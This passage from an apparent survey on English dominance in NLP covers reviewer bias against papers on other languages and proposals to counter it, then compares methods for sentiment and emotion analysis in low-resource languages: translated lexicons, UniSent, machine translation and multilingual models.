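The negative comments in the annotated set fall into four groups. In the largest (62%), reviewers demand evidence that a method works in other languages, though the paper never claimed it would. One reviewer objected that a method had been tried only on Chinese. In another 16%, reviewers accept the work but dismiss its importance, perhaps because few people would use it. Barkhordar and colleagues found these dismissals hard to spot because they often come with genuine praise. In 12%, reviewers question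 the choice of language, as in "Why restricting it to Sanskrit?", and in the remaining 9% they ask for English results as the missing proof. Of the negative comments that the detector found on English papers, 93% were demands for more languages. On papers about a single other language, 19% were dismissals and 10% were requests for English.

Positive bias is praise for the choice of language without discussion of the work, such as "More work in low-resource languages is always good." It is rarer overall than negative bias. Papers on Chinese alone had 31 reviews with negative bias and 6 with positive bias, while papers on all other single languages combined had 40 and 25. Reviewers may therefore judge the choice of Swahili more kindly than the choice of Chinese, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

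Part of the 40-fold gap comes from how the detector works. Under its instructions, a comment about language can count as bias only if the paper explicitly limits itself to particular languages. Many papers on English never do that, so complaints that they used only English are treated as valid criticism. This rule is sensible for judging a single comment, but it gives papers on English fewer chances to be counted as targets of bias.

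Negative bias also varied with the type of paper. It appeared in 2.2% of reviews of papers presenting datasets or benchmarks, but in only 0.7% of reviews of papers presenting new models. If work on other languages consists largely of datasets, the type of paper explains some of the difference between languages. It can't explain most of it, because even the rate for datasets is far below 10.5%.

Most of the figures for individual languages are unreliable because they are based on few reviews. The 25% rate for Bengali, for example, comes from 6 biased reviews out of 24. Only Chinese has enough reviews (352) for a reasonably stable estimate, which is 10.5%. Most of the papers were accepted, so the true rate is higher if biased reviews help to get papers rejected.

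### From hostile comments to rejection

Because the sample contains so few rejected papers, it can't show whether biased comments keep papers out of conferences. *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) covers both accepted and rejected papers, and models the decisions using eleven properties of each submission. Neither the number of languages (p = 0.75) nor work on languages other than English (p = 0.17) had a statistically significant effect. The conference accepted about half of the papers in the tracks for multilingual work and linguistic diversity, close to the average of 47% for fully reviewed papers. It also accepted 50% of papers on methods for low-resource settings and 46% of the rest.

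This is the best evidence against the idea that reviewers shut out work on languages other than English, but it is not conclusive. Only about 9% of the reviews were for papers that named another language, so the model could have missed a moderate effect. Researchers who expect a hostile reception may also send their work to a workshop instead, which a conference's own records would not show.

The organisers of ACL 2023 asked authors which languages they studied and reviewers which languages they could assess. They found a match for 64% of the reviews of papers on languages other than English. Reviewers with a match gave a soundness score of at least 3 out of 5 more often than those without one, by 11 percentage points. Reviewers without a match were slightly more likely to report high confidence in their judgement. The organisers did not assign reviewers at random, and they presumably found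 it easier to match papers on Chinese than on Amharic, so the papers may have differed in other ways. Still, a paper's chances of acceptance probably depend partly on whether its reviewers know the language it studies.

A preference for novelty may partly discourage work on low-resource languages, even without bias against any particular language. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026), a paper on programs that identify a text's language, describes how NLP researchers tend to regard work as incremental if it shows that a known technique still works. Yet speakers of many languages still lack tools built with known techniques. A team that uses a ten-year-old method to build the first decent sentiment classifier for a language may have trouble publishing it at a leading conference, even if the classifier is very useful.

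### Whether new data follows

The step from published papers to new data has the least direct evidence. Søgaard illustrates it by simulating a product that learns from its users. The simulation starts with 55 users, 5 of them from a minority group, and each group grows in proportion to how well the product works for it. The performance gap between the groups widens over time. Because Søgaard used artificial data and assumed that growth follows performance, the simulation shows that such a feedback loop is possible but doesn't show that one exists in research.

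English's share of hate speech datasets appears fairly constant, at about two-fifths. If new datasets behaved in the same way, that share would be expected to rise. The process may be strong enough to preserve English's lead without increasing its share.

Some researchers do work on many languages. Blasi and colleagues describe two projects, Universal Dependencies and UniMorph, that collect grammatical data. Contributors get a publication or co-authorship, and even a small dataset is useful if it is carefully prepared. In the tasks these projects serve, published tests covered about 90 languages for sentence structure and 140 for word forms, while the standard tests for question answering covered only 17. This suggests that academic rewards can encourage work on many languages when the work needs expertise more than money. It is less clear that the same approach would work for translation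 or speech, which need far more data and computing power.

### The proposal to suspend English research

Søgaard thinks encouragement has failed and proposes three stronger measures borrowed from climate policy. Conferences could cap the number of English papers and let laboratories trade their quotas. They could tax English work through higher fees, lower review scores or exclusion from awards. Or they could reject all papers on English for a year, which he compares to car-free Sundays and considers the least intrusive and bureaucratic of the three. ACL accepted 702 papers in 2022, and he argues that that many papers on other languages would be a big step. He expects the field to adapt quickly because many researchers would only have to change their data. He leaves open which measure to choose.

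The most practical argument for using English is that it gives researchers a shared language for comparing methods. If 702 papers were spread evenly over 100 languages, each language would have about seven papers, and it would be hard to tell whether one method was better than another. Tests with the same content in several languages reduce this problem. XNLI, for example, tests whether a system can tell if one sentence follows from another, using the same questions in 15 languages. But a field that relied on such tests would concentrate on the languages they cover.

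Many researchers also have no data in another language. Søgaard replies that such data often exists and that creating more would be good for the field. This is a fair answer for a large laboratory, but a student with a year left and no annotation budget would find it much harder to switch languages. Søgaard recognises the problem and suggests allowing each institution a few English papers. He also expects some researchers to get around a ban on English papers by machine-translating an English dataset, but he thinks the ban would still do more good than harm.

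Others may defend English research by arguing that its methods eventually help everyone. Søgaard compares this to the argument that tax cuts for the rich eventually benefit the poor. He notes that NLP researchers usually take their idea of fairness from the philosopher John Rawls, who accepted inequality if it helped the worst-off. In his view this leaves a loophole, because no one can be sure in advance that the benefits will arrive. This uncertainty is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it also applies to his proposal for a year without English, which could produce better methods for many languages or mostly hurried papers that nobody builds on.

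A ban on English might also fail to help the languages with the fewest resources, because researchers would probably move to the next most convenient language. Chinese already accounts for about half of the papers on a single language other than English. *Practising responsibility* (2025), which describes a university course on ethics in NLP, includes a student's better idea that conferences could require papers to cover languages with particular traits, such as a non-Latin alphabet, complex word forms or flexible word order. Ruder's milder suggestions need no enforcement. He asks anyone creating a dataset to reserve half of the annotation budget for a second language, and anyone testing a model to try the same task in another language.

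### What conferences have done instead

The main conferences did not adopt the ban, as the large number of English papers from 2023 to 2025 shows. They have mostly tried to change reviewers' behavior. ACL Rolling Review, which many of these conferences use for reviewing, tells reviewers not to count testing a method only on a language other than English as a weakness, because "the same is true of NLP research that tests only on English". It also warns them against calling a topic too niche or demanding experiments that the paper's claims don't require. Since October 2024, authors have been able to report common problems with reviews to the chair handling their paper.

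Guidelines evidently don't stop these comments, since Barkhordar and colleagues found them in reviews written after the warning was in place. The warning may have made them less common, but nobody has a comparable figure from before it. Training is also unlikely to reach every reviewer. In a survey after ACL 2023, 13% of the reviewers who answered said they would probably never find time for it in any format. Barkhordar and colleagues suggest screening reviews with their detector, which wouldn't depend on reviewers reading the rules.

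Conferences have also created special themes and tracks for research on low-resource languages. The special theme of ACL 2022 was language diversity, "from low-resource to endangered languages", and LREC added a track for under-resourced languages the same year (SIGUL, 2022). ACL 2023 had a Linguistic Diversity track, but it received only 18 direct submissions, compared with 85 for the track on multilingual work and 252 for the one on large language models. A special track can supply interested reviewers, but it gives researchers who already have an English dataset little reason to look for one in another language.

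From October 2026, ACL Rolling Review guarantees a review only to submissions that come with a qualified person to help with reviewing, and each person can support at most two papers. The rule is meant to keep submissions within reviewers' capacity. It could be harder to meet for a new group that works on its own language and has no experienced reviewer than for an established laboratory working on English.

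## Moving English sentiment tools into other languages by dictionary and translation

In the 2000s, researchers began converting English resources as a shortcut for languages with little sentiment data, either by translating English word lists or by running whole texts through machine translation. The main experiments date from 2012 to 2021, and translation systems have improved a great deal since then, so the error rates are out of date. But some causes of error are unrelated to translation quality, and those still matter.

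### Translating word lists

A program can move a sentiment lexicon into another language by looking up each English word in a bilingual dictionary and giving the word's score to its translation. If "good" has a score of +1, Spanish *bueno* gets +1 too. This can fail because a dictionary often lists several translations, only some of which fit the English score, and may omit inflected forms or phrases. Even a correct translation may get the wrong score if speakers of the other language use the word differently.

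*Sentiment/Subjectivity Analysis Survey for Languages other than English* (2016) describes an early attempt by Mihalcea and colleagues to separate subjective Romanian text, which expresses opinions or feelings, from objective text. They translated English phrases into Romanian word by word and searched the web to see whether anyone used the results. When they checked the translated list by hand, only a small fraction of the words were still subjective. For example, the English word "memories" has emotional overtones, but its Romanian translation meant the power of retaining information.

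A later test in Arabic went much better. Mohammad, Salameh and Kiritchenko (2015), in *How Translation Alters Sentiment*, translated an English lexicon with Google Translate and had a native Arabic speaker check 300 of the entries, a third each positive, negative and neutral. The translation had the same sentiment as the English word in 265 cases (88%). About 10% of the errors were plain mistranslations, and 39% were translations into a related word with a different sentiment. In the rest, the translation was correct, but the Arabic word had a different main sense (29%) or different associations for Arabic speakers (23%). The error percentages are rough because they cover only about 30 words.

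The two results may not conflict. The Romanian check tested whether a translated word still expressed any opinion or feeling, and a mildly emotional word can easily lose that in translation, whereas a third of the Arabic sample was neutral from the start.

Translated lists also helped, though less than a native one. Mohammad and colleagues trained a classifier on social media posts in Levantine Arabic, the dialect group of Syria and its neighbours, and it labelled 62.0% of posts correctly. Adding the best translated lexicon raised this to 63.5%, adding a lexicon made from Arabic tweets instead raised it to 65.3%, and adding both raised it to between 66% and 67%. The native lexicon took little manual work. It started from 483 dialect words that other researchers had already marked as positive or negative. A program collected tweets with those words as hashtags, then scored other words by how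 much more often they appeared in the positive tweets than in the negative ones.

### UniSent: word lists from the New Testament

Many languages have no digital dictionary but do have a translation of the New Testament. In *UniSent*, Asgari, Braune and colleagues (2019) used New Testament translations to make sentiment lexicons for 1,242 languages from a single English lexicon.

An alignment program compares each verse with its English counterpart and estimates which words correspond. The researchers then replace the English words with their labels, so that a word in the other language is paired with "positive" or "negative" rather than "joy" or "sin". A word may be paired with a positive label in one verse and a negative label in another, so they use a statistical test (chi-squared) to find words that occur with one label much more often than expected by chance. Those words make up the lexicon.

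This gives a list of biblical vocabulary, which is of little use for analyzing phone reviews. To label other words, Asgari and colleagues use embeddings built from ordinary text in the language, such as Wikipedia or tweets. Embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts are close together. A classifier learns from the biblical words which regions are positive and which are negative, and can then label any word that has an embedding.

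Some words also change sentiment between the Bible and Twitter. Spanish *sensual* is close to words for sin in the New Testament but has a positive sense in tweets. The researchers detect such changes by calculating a word's distance from every other word, as a share of the total, in each kind of text. If the shares are p₁, p₂ and so on in the Bible and q₁, q₂ and so on in the tweets, the word's drift is

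λ = p₁ ln(p₁ ÷ q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂ ÷ q₂) + …,

and the classifier gives the word a weight of 1 ÷ λ. Suppose there are only three other words. If a word's shares are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in the Bible and 0.25, 0.3 and 0.45 in tweets, its drift is 0.008. If the shares in tweets are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 instead, the drift is 0.275, and the word counts for about 34 times less.

Asgari and colleagues could compare the results with hand-made lexicons in only five languages. The scores are macro-F1 for sorting words into positive and negative:

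| Language | Trained on a hand-made lexicon | Trained on UniSent | UniSent with drift weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 87 | 81 | 78 |
| German | 87 | 81 | 80 |
| Macedonian | 84 | 77 | 78 |
| French | 83 | 72 | 74 |
| Spanish | 80 | 76 | 77 |

Without the weights, UniSent scored 4 to 11 points below the hand-made lexicons, which is impressive for a method that needs no labelling in the target language. The weights helped in three languages and hurt in two. In a separate test, the researchers predicted whether Twitter emoticons were positive or negative in German, Italian, French and Spanish, and scored between 73 and 79.

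The tests therefore covered only six of the 1,242 languages, all European and with plenty of text. Asgari and colleagues assume that accuracy would be similar in any low-resource language that has embeddings for the relevant kind of text, and they describe embeddings as easy to obtain. This is doubtful for most of the languages covered, because good embeddings need a lot of ordinary text, and the languages in class 0 of the ranking by Joshi and colleagues have almost none. Alignment may also work less well in languages that express more in a single word. In Swahili, the program could match *sipendi* ("I do not like") with "like" and give it a positive score. Because the tests used only single words or emoticons, they also don't show how well the lexicons would label sentences, even in German.

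### Two ways to use machine translation

Suppose a team wants to analyse Hausa reviews but has labelled reviews only in English. It can translate each Hausa review into English and run an English classifier on the result. Or it can translate the English reviews into Hausa, keep their labels, and train a Hausa classifier on them.

Translation errors have different effects depending on whether a team translates the input or the training data. An error in the input affects only the review in which it occurs. If the translation turns "not good" into "good", the classifier will label that review positive. In the training data, the same error attaches a negative label to the Hausa for "good". One such mistake among thousands of examples does little harm, but if the translation system makes it regularly, the classifier will learn it and apply it to every review.

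A classifier trained on translated data runs without a translation system, which makes it cheaper and faster to use. But its training data is English speakers' writing, translated into the rather standard language that translation systems produce. That data won't include Hausa slang, or complaints about products that only people in Nigeria or Niger buy.

### Translated training data in European languages

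An early and influential study suggested that translated training data works well. In *Multilingual Sentiment Analysis using Machine Translation?*, Balahur and Turchi (2012) used three systems to translate positive and negative passages from *New York Times* articles into French, German and Spanish, with 943 passages for training and 357 for testing. People corrected the test translations. The basic classifier had an F1 score of 0.685 in English and between 0.633 and 0.664 in the other languages. Balahur and Turchi reported a drop of at most 8 points across all the versions they tried, and concluded that machine translation was ready to supply training data.

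The drop is larger than it looks. Of the 357 test passages, 250 were negative, and the F1 score was weighted by the size of each class, so a program that labels every passage negative would score about 0.58. The English classifier scored only about 0.11 higher than that, and the French, German and Spanish classifiers lost between a fifth and a half of this advantage. The test was also easy, because the French, German and Spanish passages were translated from English, like the training data.

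In 2014, Balahur, Turchi and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers on 60,798 tweets originally written in Spanish (*Resource Creation and Evaluation for Multilingual Sentiment Analysis in Social Media Texts*). They trained one classifier on 6,688 English tweets translated into Spanish, another on 7,219 tweets written in Spanish, and others on mixtures of the two.

| Training data | Macro-F1 | Share of negative tweets found |
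|---|---|---|
| Translated tweets only | 49 | 23% |
| Translated, plus a quarter of the Spanish tweets | 57 | 51% |
| Translated, plus half | 60 | 59% |
| Translated, plus three quarters | 62 | 62% |
| Translated, plus all | 61 | 64% |
| Spanish tweets only | 61 | 64% |

The classifier trained only on translations missed more than three quarters of the negative tweets, too many for it to be useful for tracking complaints. Training on about 1,800 real Spanish tweets made up most of the difference. Once all the Spanish tweets were in the training data, the translated ones did not improve the overall score.

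Other factors besides translation probably contributed to the poor result. Only 14% of the English training tweets were negative, compared with 29% of the Spanish ones, which biased the classifier against labeling tweets negative. The experiment also didn't include a classifier trained on just a quarter of the Spanish tweets (1,800), which might have done as well as one trained on those tweets plus the translations.

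### Arabic posts translated into English

Mohammad and colleagues tested both methods on the same 1,199 Levantine Arabic posts, which already had human translations. They had both people and programs label the translations, and took Arabic speakers' labels for the original posts as the correct answers. The Arabic speakers agreed with one another 73.8% of the time, which is a realistic upper limit for the accuracy of the other labels.

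| Text | Labelled by | Match with the Arabic speakers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original Arabic | Arabic program | 65.3% |
| Human translation | People | 71.3% |
| Human translation | English program | 67.7% |
| Machine translation | People | 57.2% |
| Machine translation | English program | 62.1% |

An English sentiment program run on machine translations scored only about 3 points lower than an Arabic program run on the originals. On 2,000 tweets from Syria, the two scored almost the same, 79.2% and 79.4%.

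The English sentiment program labelled machine-translated Arabic posts more accurately than people did, because it had been trained on other machine-translated posts with the labels Arabic speakers had given the originals. The translation system consistently turned a prayer meaning "God grant victory" into "God forsake", which people reading the English labelled negative. In the program's training data, posts with "God forsake" were labelled positive, so it labelled new ones correctly. A consistent mistranslation does little harm if the classifier can learn the sentiment of the original phrase.

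The good result therefore required about a thousand posts labelled by Arabic speakers. A team with no labelled Arabic would have to use a classifier trained on ordinary English, which would presumably make the same mistake as the human readers.

When Mohammad and colleagues translated labelled English tweets into Arabic and added them to the Arabic training posts, accuracy fell from 62.0% to 42.8%, below the 48.0% that a program would get by labelling every post negative. They attributed the drop to how much translated Arabic differs from the Arabic that people write. Differences in the mix of labels don't seem to be the main reason, since choosing English tweets to match the mix in the Arabic posts brought only small improvements.

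Even a flawless translation would leave some mismatch between translated training data and real text, because people in different countries review different things and complain about them in different ways. Duh, Fujino and Nagata argued in *Is Machine Translation Ripe for Cross-Lingual Sentiment Classification?* (2011) that machine translation does not cause the mismatch.

### How a good review becomes a bad one

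Saadany and Orăsan (2020), in *Is it Great or Terrible?*, examined how Google Translate handled Arabic book reviews from Goodreads. The reviews mix Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, with dialects, mostly Egyptian. One review contains the single word *mahabbithash*, Egyptian for "I didn't like it". It negates *habbit-ha* ("I loved it" or "I liked it") by adding *ma-* at the beginning and *-sh* at the end, whereas Standard Arabic normally negates a verb with a separate word. Google Translate missed the negation and produced "I love it".

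An English lexicon program that gives "love" and "like" a score of +1 would then give this review +1 instead of −1. Nothing in "I love it" suggests an error, so neither a better English classifier nor a human reader of the translation could recover the right answer.

Dialect can also reverse a word's sentiment without any negation. *Rahib* means "terrible" in Standard Arabic but often "great" in dialect, and *fazi'* is similar. Google Translate turned one enthusiastic review into "The novel is horrible, I advise everyone to read it". It translated positive uses of such words as negative about 65% of the time. It did even worse with idioms, mistranslating almost all of the frequent ones. For example, a book whose "blood is light" is a funny book, but the English translation kept the literal reference to blood.

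To find likely translation errors, Saadany and Orăsan ran a commercial English sentiment program on about 13,000 translated sentences and compared the results with the reviewers' star ratings. The program labelled around 4,000 sentences from good reviews as negative and around 2,000 from bad reviews as positive. These mismatches made up nearly half of the sentences, but some may have causes other than mistranslation. The researchers had split long reviews into pieces of up to 20 words, and a five-star review may well contain a sentence about a dull chapter. The program could also have made mistakes.

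They then trained a translation model on reviews in which they had corrected the words with opposite meanings. It had an F1 score of 0.81 on those words, compared with 0.12 for Google Translate. But its input is text in which people have already tagged each such word as positive or negative, so the model doesn't have to work out the meaning from context, which is the hard part.

Dialect and negation also cause trouble in other languages. Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues (2021) found in *Challenges in Translation of Emotions in Multilingual User-Generated Content*, a study of tweets, that Google Translate's Portuguese version of "A trip to the dentist never gets easier" meant that a trip to the dentist had never been easier. Native speakers examined tweets that a classifier had flagged as possible errors. They found the emotion mistranslated in about 8% of the flagged tweets translated from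 Spanish into English, 27% from English into Spanish, 41% from English into Arabic and 61% from English into Romanian. The rates for all tweets would be lower, because the sample contained only flagged ones. Slang and dialect accounted for 60% of the problems in translating from Arabic, and negation for about 7%.

BLEU, the standard automatic score for translations, barely reflects these errors. It measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one, so a mistake that reverses the sentiment lowers the score no more than a harmless one. In an example from Saadany and colleagues, an Arabic tweet about an amount of happiness was translated into English as an amount of anger and still scored 0.76 out of 1. A translation system's BLEU score can therefore rise steadily without the system getting equally better at conveying sentiment.

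### Emotion words that do not line up

Current systems should make far fewer mistakes with Egyptian negation or common idioms than Google Translate did in 2020, but readers sometimes disagree about the sentiment even when the translation is accurate. Mohammad and colleagues asked a judge fluent in Arabic and English to explain 100 cases in which the label for a human translation differed from the label for the Arabic original. The judge attributed 73 of them at least partly to cultural differences and 41 to bad translation. For machine translations of the same collection, the figures were 10 for cultural differences and 95 for bad translation. The cases were not typical, because the researchers chose those where the Arabic annotators agreed most and the English program got the original sentiment right. Still, culture plausibly accounts for more of the remaining disagreement when the translation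 is better.

In one of these posts, the writer says "honestly... I have no comment". English readers labelled it neutral, but in Arabic conversation the phrase often expresses disapproval, a little like "I am speechless". Another post is a prayer for God to have mercy on the dead and cure the sick. Arabic speakers all labelled it positive, while English readers mostly saw the death and illness and labelled it negative. If a translator added an explanation, the program would be analysing the explanation instead of the post.

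Emotion vocabulary also differs between languages. In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, Jackson and colleagues (2019) studied this through colexification, the use of one word for two concepts. Persian, for example, has a word for both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one for both grief and anxiety. If many languages in a family use the same word for two emotions, their speakers probably regard those emotions as similar. The researchers used data from 2,474 languages to build a network of emotion concepts for each of 20 language families, then compared the networks.

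The networks varied considerably between language families, and families that were geographically close tended to have more similar ones. A translator who has to choose between "grief" and "anxiety" for the Dargwa word that covers both may have to specify what the writer left open. This is a serious problem for a program that sorts text into joy, fear, anger and sadness. It matters less for positive and negative labels, because in every family emotions were distinguished mainly by whether they are pleasant or unpleasant and how much they arouse the body. Grief and anxiety are both unpleasant, so a program that only labels text as positive or negative gets the right answer with either translation.

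### When translating into English is good enough

Translation can still be a good choice, because the tools available in a team's own language may be worse. The 2016 survey describes a study of Chinese reviews by Wan and colleagues in which translating the reviews into English and using an English lexicon gave better results than using a Chinese lexicon on the originals. It also covers a study of hotel reviews in French, German, Spanish and Dutch, in which translation again did better than lexicons. A method that learned from the reviews themselves, starting with little more than the words for "good", "bad" and "very", did better than both. *Sentiment Analysis for Multilingual Corpora*, by Galeshchuk, Qiu and Jourdan, reports up to 86% accuracy from translating Polish, Slovenian and Croatian tweets into English and training a classifier on the translations.

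In the Slavic and Arabic experiments, the classifier learned from translated text, and in the Arabic one its labels came from speakers of the language. That seems to be the most favourable setting. But a team that already has labelled data could train a classifier in the original language, so translation is worthwhile only if the English tools are much better. Balamurali, Khapra and Bhattacharyya (2013) argued in *Lost in Translation* that it usually isn't. They found that even the best translation-based systems did no better than one trained on a few labelled documents in the language itself. Similarly, the Spanish scores rose quickly when Balahur and colleagues added real tweets. Large language models weaken the argument somewhat, because a team can now get a usable English label without training anything, though it still needs a labelled test set.

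A hotel that wants to answer each unhappy guest needs the right label for every review, but a researcher following public opinion may need only the right proportions. The Arabic speakers labeled 41.5% of the Levantine posts positive. The English program labeled 42.9% positive after machine translation, which was closer than the Arabic program's 39.8%. But both programs almost never labeled posts neutral, so they overestimated the negative share. Proportions are accurate only if the errors in each direction roughly cancel, and they don't when a translation system repeatedly turns "great" into "terrible" but seldom does the reverse.

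Finally, a translation system has to exist. Balamurali, Joshi and Bhattacharyya (2012), in *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Analysis for Indian Languages using Linked WordNets*, pointed out that most pairs of languages had none. Coverage is much better now, but even a project as large as *Omnilingual MT*, which covers 1,600 languages, leaves out more than 5,000. Zamir and colleagues also fall back on translation into English for the languages with the least web text. These languages probably have little parallel text for training a translation system too, so teams working on them, who have few alternatives, will often have to rely on the weakest translations.

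## How multilingual models read sentiment in languages they have seen little of

Since about 2019, researchers have been able to label sentiment in a language that has neither labelled data nor a translation system. They train one model on text in many languages, fine-tune it on English examples of positive and negative text, and then run it directly on text in a language such as Hausa. More recently, many have skipped the English examples and prompted a large language model to label the text. Both methods work well in some low-resource languages and badly in others. The newest scores range from about 90 for Nepali to about 60 for Setswana.

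### From English labels to another language

Cross-lingual transfer begins with a vocabulary of words and parts of words shared by all the languages. The model can build a word that isn't in the vocabulary from smaller pieces. Multilingual BERT (mBERT), an early model of this kind, has about 120,000 pieces for around a hundred languages. The single-language BERT models that Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023) used in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* have about 30,000 each.

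Developers then pretrain the model on unlabelled text in all the languages. The same network processes every language, so sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar internal representations (lists of numbers), even in different languages.

Developers then add a small classifier, fine-tune the model on labeled English reviews, and run it on reviews in another language, such as Japanese. The classifier was not fine-tuned on any Japanese examples, but it can still label the reviews correctly if the model represents a Japanese complaint much as it represents an English one.

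Suppose that the model represents each review by only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and that the classifier has learned from English reviews to calculate

2h₁ − h₂

and to answer "positive" if the result is above zero. An English complaint with the numbers −0.8 and 0.5 gets −2.1, which is correctly negative. If the pretraining text included plenty of Swahili, the Swahili version might have −0.6 and 0.4 and get −1.6. In a language with very little text, the same complaint might have 0.2 and 0.1. The result is then 0.3, and the program calls the complaint positive.

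Models lose accuracy when they are trained in one language and tested in another, even when both languages are well-resourced. *Zero-Shot to Full-Resource* (2026) covers a harder task, finding the aspects of a product or service that a review mentions and labelling the sentiment towards each. Across Czech, German, Spanish, French, Dutch and Russian, a BERT classifier had an average F1 of 59 when trained on labels in the test language, and 48 when trained only on labels in other languages. Machine-translated training data brought no real improvement (48), and artificially code-switched data raised the score slightly (51).

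An instructed LLM needs no fine-tuning for sentiment analysis, because its developers have already trained it to follow instructions. It answers by predicting the most likely continuation of the request, such as "negative". For Nepali, *NEPSEE* (Baral, Nepal and Basnet, 2026) reused its instructions for human annotators in the request and allowed "don't know" as an answer. Users can also include a few labelled examples in the request, a method called few-shot prompting.

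Results depend on how the user words the request. In *BRIGHTER*, Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) tried three wordings of the same English instruction for an emotion test described below, and the scores of four models varied by 4 to 8 points. English instructions also usually worked better than instructions in the language of the text, especially for Hausa, Marathi and Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. A Hausa speaker may therefore get better results by writing the instruction in English.

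### Why the methods fail

The most obvious cause of poor performance is a lack of pretraining text. *AfroBench* (2023), a set of tests for African languages, found the best results in Swahili, which had over 2.4 GB of text, and the worst in Wolof, which had about 5 MB. Muhammad and colleagues tested mDeBERTa on recognizing emotions in Igbo and Yoruba, neither of which was in its pretraining text, and it scored only about 10 in both. Adding more languages to a model doesn't necessarily solve this, because they all share the same network. In *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, Marivate (2026) notes that models covering more than a hundred languages often represented the smaller ones poorly until developers trained them further on those languages.

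Software designed for another script can also damage the text before the model processes it. Nepali uses the Devanagari script, which writes many vowels as marks attached to consonants. Baral and colleagues found that three Nepali BERT models removed accents by default, which does little harm in English but deletes about 45% of these marks and similar signs. Changing the setting raised one model's macro-F1 from 79 to 88 but lowered another's from 82 to 72, evidently because the second model's pretraining text had lost the marks too. A low score for a language may therefore come from an unchecked software setting.

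Training on a standard language can help a model read a related dialect. mDeBERTa was pretrained on no Algerian Arabic text but scored 36 in it, probably because it had learned from Standard Arabic. Dialects can still be harder for models. The LLM with the best average on the emotion test scored 52 in Brazilian Portuguese and 40 in Mozambican Portuguese. Part of that difference may come from the texts, since only the Mozambican set included news.

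Grammar may matter as well. Joshi and colleagues used a database that describes languages by 192 features, such as the order of verb and object, each with several possible categories. Of the 1,139 categories, 549 occur in languages of classes 0 to 2 but in none of the better-resourced languages. The four features with the most categories missing from those better-resourced languages all concern negation, which is a worry for sentiment analysis. A model fine-tuned on English learns how "not" changes "good", but it may learn nothing useful about a language that marks negation in two places.

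The figure of 549 overstates the problem, because many of the categories are very rare. One of the negation features applies to only 38 languages yet has 23 missing categories, so a typical category covers one or two languages. Joshi and colleagues also compared results on a test that has a program match English sentences with their translations. The error rate was 61% for Amharic, which has nine of the missing categories, and 8% for Arabic, a related language that has none. But Breton, with seven, had an error rate of 84%, while Kabyle, with eight, had 39%. Unusual grammar may well make transfer harder, but these figures can't separate its effect from that of having little text.

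Code-switching causes problems even when a model was trained on plenty of text in both languages, because most of that text contains only one language at a time. People who mix Tamil and English online also often write the Tamil in Latin letters, so the model may not recognize words it learned in Tamil script.

### Word lists against English reviews

A multilingual word list might be a better guide than English reviews to sentiment in other languages. Koto, Beck and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Zero-shot Sentiment Analysis in Low-Resource Languages Using a Multilingual Sentiment Lexicon*. They began with Mohammad's English list of 19,965 words, which people had scored for pleasantness, and its machine translations into 108 languages. They then added about 20,000 words from Panlex, a multilingual dictionary, in 15 languages that the translations did not cover.

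They then trained existing multilingual models to predict the scores of single words, without labelled sentences in any language, and ran the models on whole sentences. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on labelled English sentences and also prompted three LLMs, of which GPT-3.5 did best. The tests covered 34 languages and language mixtures. The results below exclude English and are F1 scores for three labels, weighted by how common each label is. XLM-R and mT5 are the large versions of two multilingual models.

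| Test languages | Datasets | XLM-R, English sentences | XLM-R, word list | mT5, word list | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High- and medium-resource | 5 | 70.6 | 64.4 | 59.6 | 67.7 |
| Local languages of Indonesia | 10 | 49.6 | 52.8 | 54.0 | 48.5 |
| African languages | 15 | 37.4 | 42.5 | 45.1 | 38.1 |
| Code-switched text | 3 | 36.7 | 64.7 | 62.1 | 50.4 |

Training on English sentences worked better than training on the word list for languages such as Spanish and Russian, but worse for all the others. The word list raised XLM-R's average score across the four groups from 49 to 56, but that average gives three code-switched datasets as much weight as 15 African ones. If each dataset counts equally, the score rises from 46 to 51.

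The large gain on code-switched text is partly due to how the test was set up. Two of the three datasets contain no neutral examples, so a model loses points on them whenever it answers "neutral". When positive and negative were the only options, XLM-R still scored much higher after training on the word list (76) than after training on English sentences (54).

Koto and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained only on single words may handle negation badly. Like other translated lists, theirs also contains words whose sentiment changed in translation. English "cottage", for example, became Indonesian *gubuk*, which is closer to "shack" and probably more negative. The researchers tried to remove such words automatically, but their filter relied on a model trained on English scores. In a sample of 100 words the filter removed, the original score was right, or better than the model's, for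 63.

Labelling a few sentences in each language helped more than training on English or on the word list alone. Koto and colleagues trained mBERT on 100 labelled sentences per language and used 50 more for tuning. One person could label all 150 in an afternoon. The model's average score was 57, or 62 if it had learned from the word list first. Without these sentences, it scored 32 after training on English and 49 after training on the word list. The averages cover slightly different sets of languages, but the gap is much too large for that to explain.

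GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so these results are no longer evidence that a word list beats an LLM. The comparison between word lists and English sentences is less outdated because it used the same models for both.

### Emotion in 28 languages

BRIGHTER tests emotion recognition, which is harder than labelling text as positive or negative. Muhammad and colleagues collected nearly 100,000 short texts in 28 languages, mostly low-resource ones, and had fluent speakers mark each for anger, sadness, fear, disgust, joy and surprise. A text can have several emotions or none. An emotion counts as present if at least two annotators chose it and its average intensity, on a scale from 0 to 3, is above 0.5. Crowdsourcing sites had enough annotators for English, Russian, Ukrainian and Tatar, but for the other languages the team recruited speakers directly.

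The researchers gave five open LLMs eight examples each and asked them to reason before answering. The best, Qwen2.5-72B, averaged a macro-F1 of 50. They then used the data, with four more languages, for a competition that drew final submissions from more than 200 teams (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025, *SemEval-2025 Task 11*). Teams could train on labelled text in the test language in one track, and only on labelled text in other languages in another. The table gives the best score in each setting, multiplied by 100.

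| Language | Prompted open LLM | Competition, with labels in the language | Competition, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 79.7 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| English | 65.6 | 82.3 | 79.7 |
| Hausa | 51.9 | 75.1 | 70.9 |
| Mozambican Portuguese | 40.4 | 54.8 | 55.5 |
| Igbo | 37.4 | 60.0 | 60.5 |
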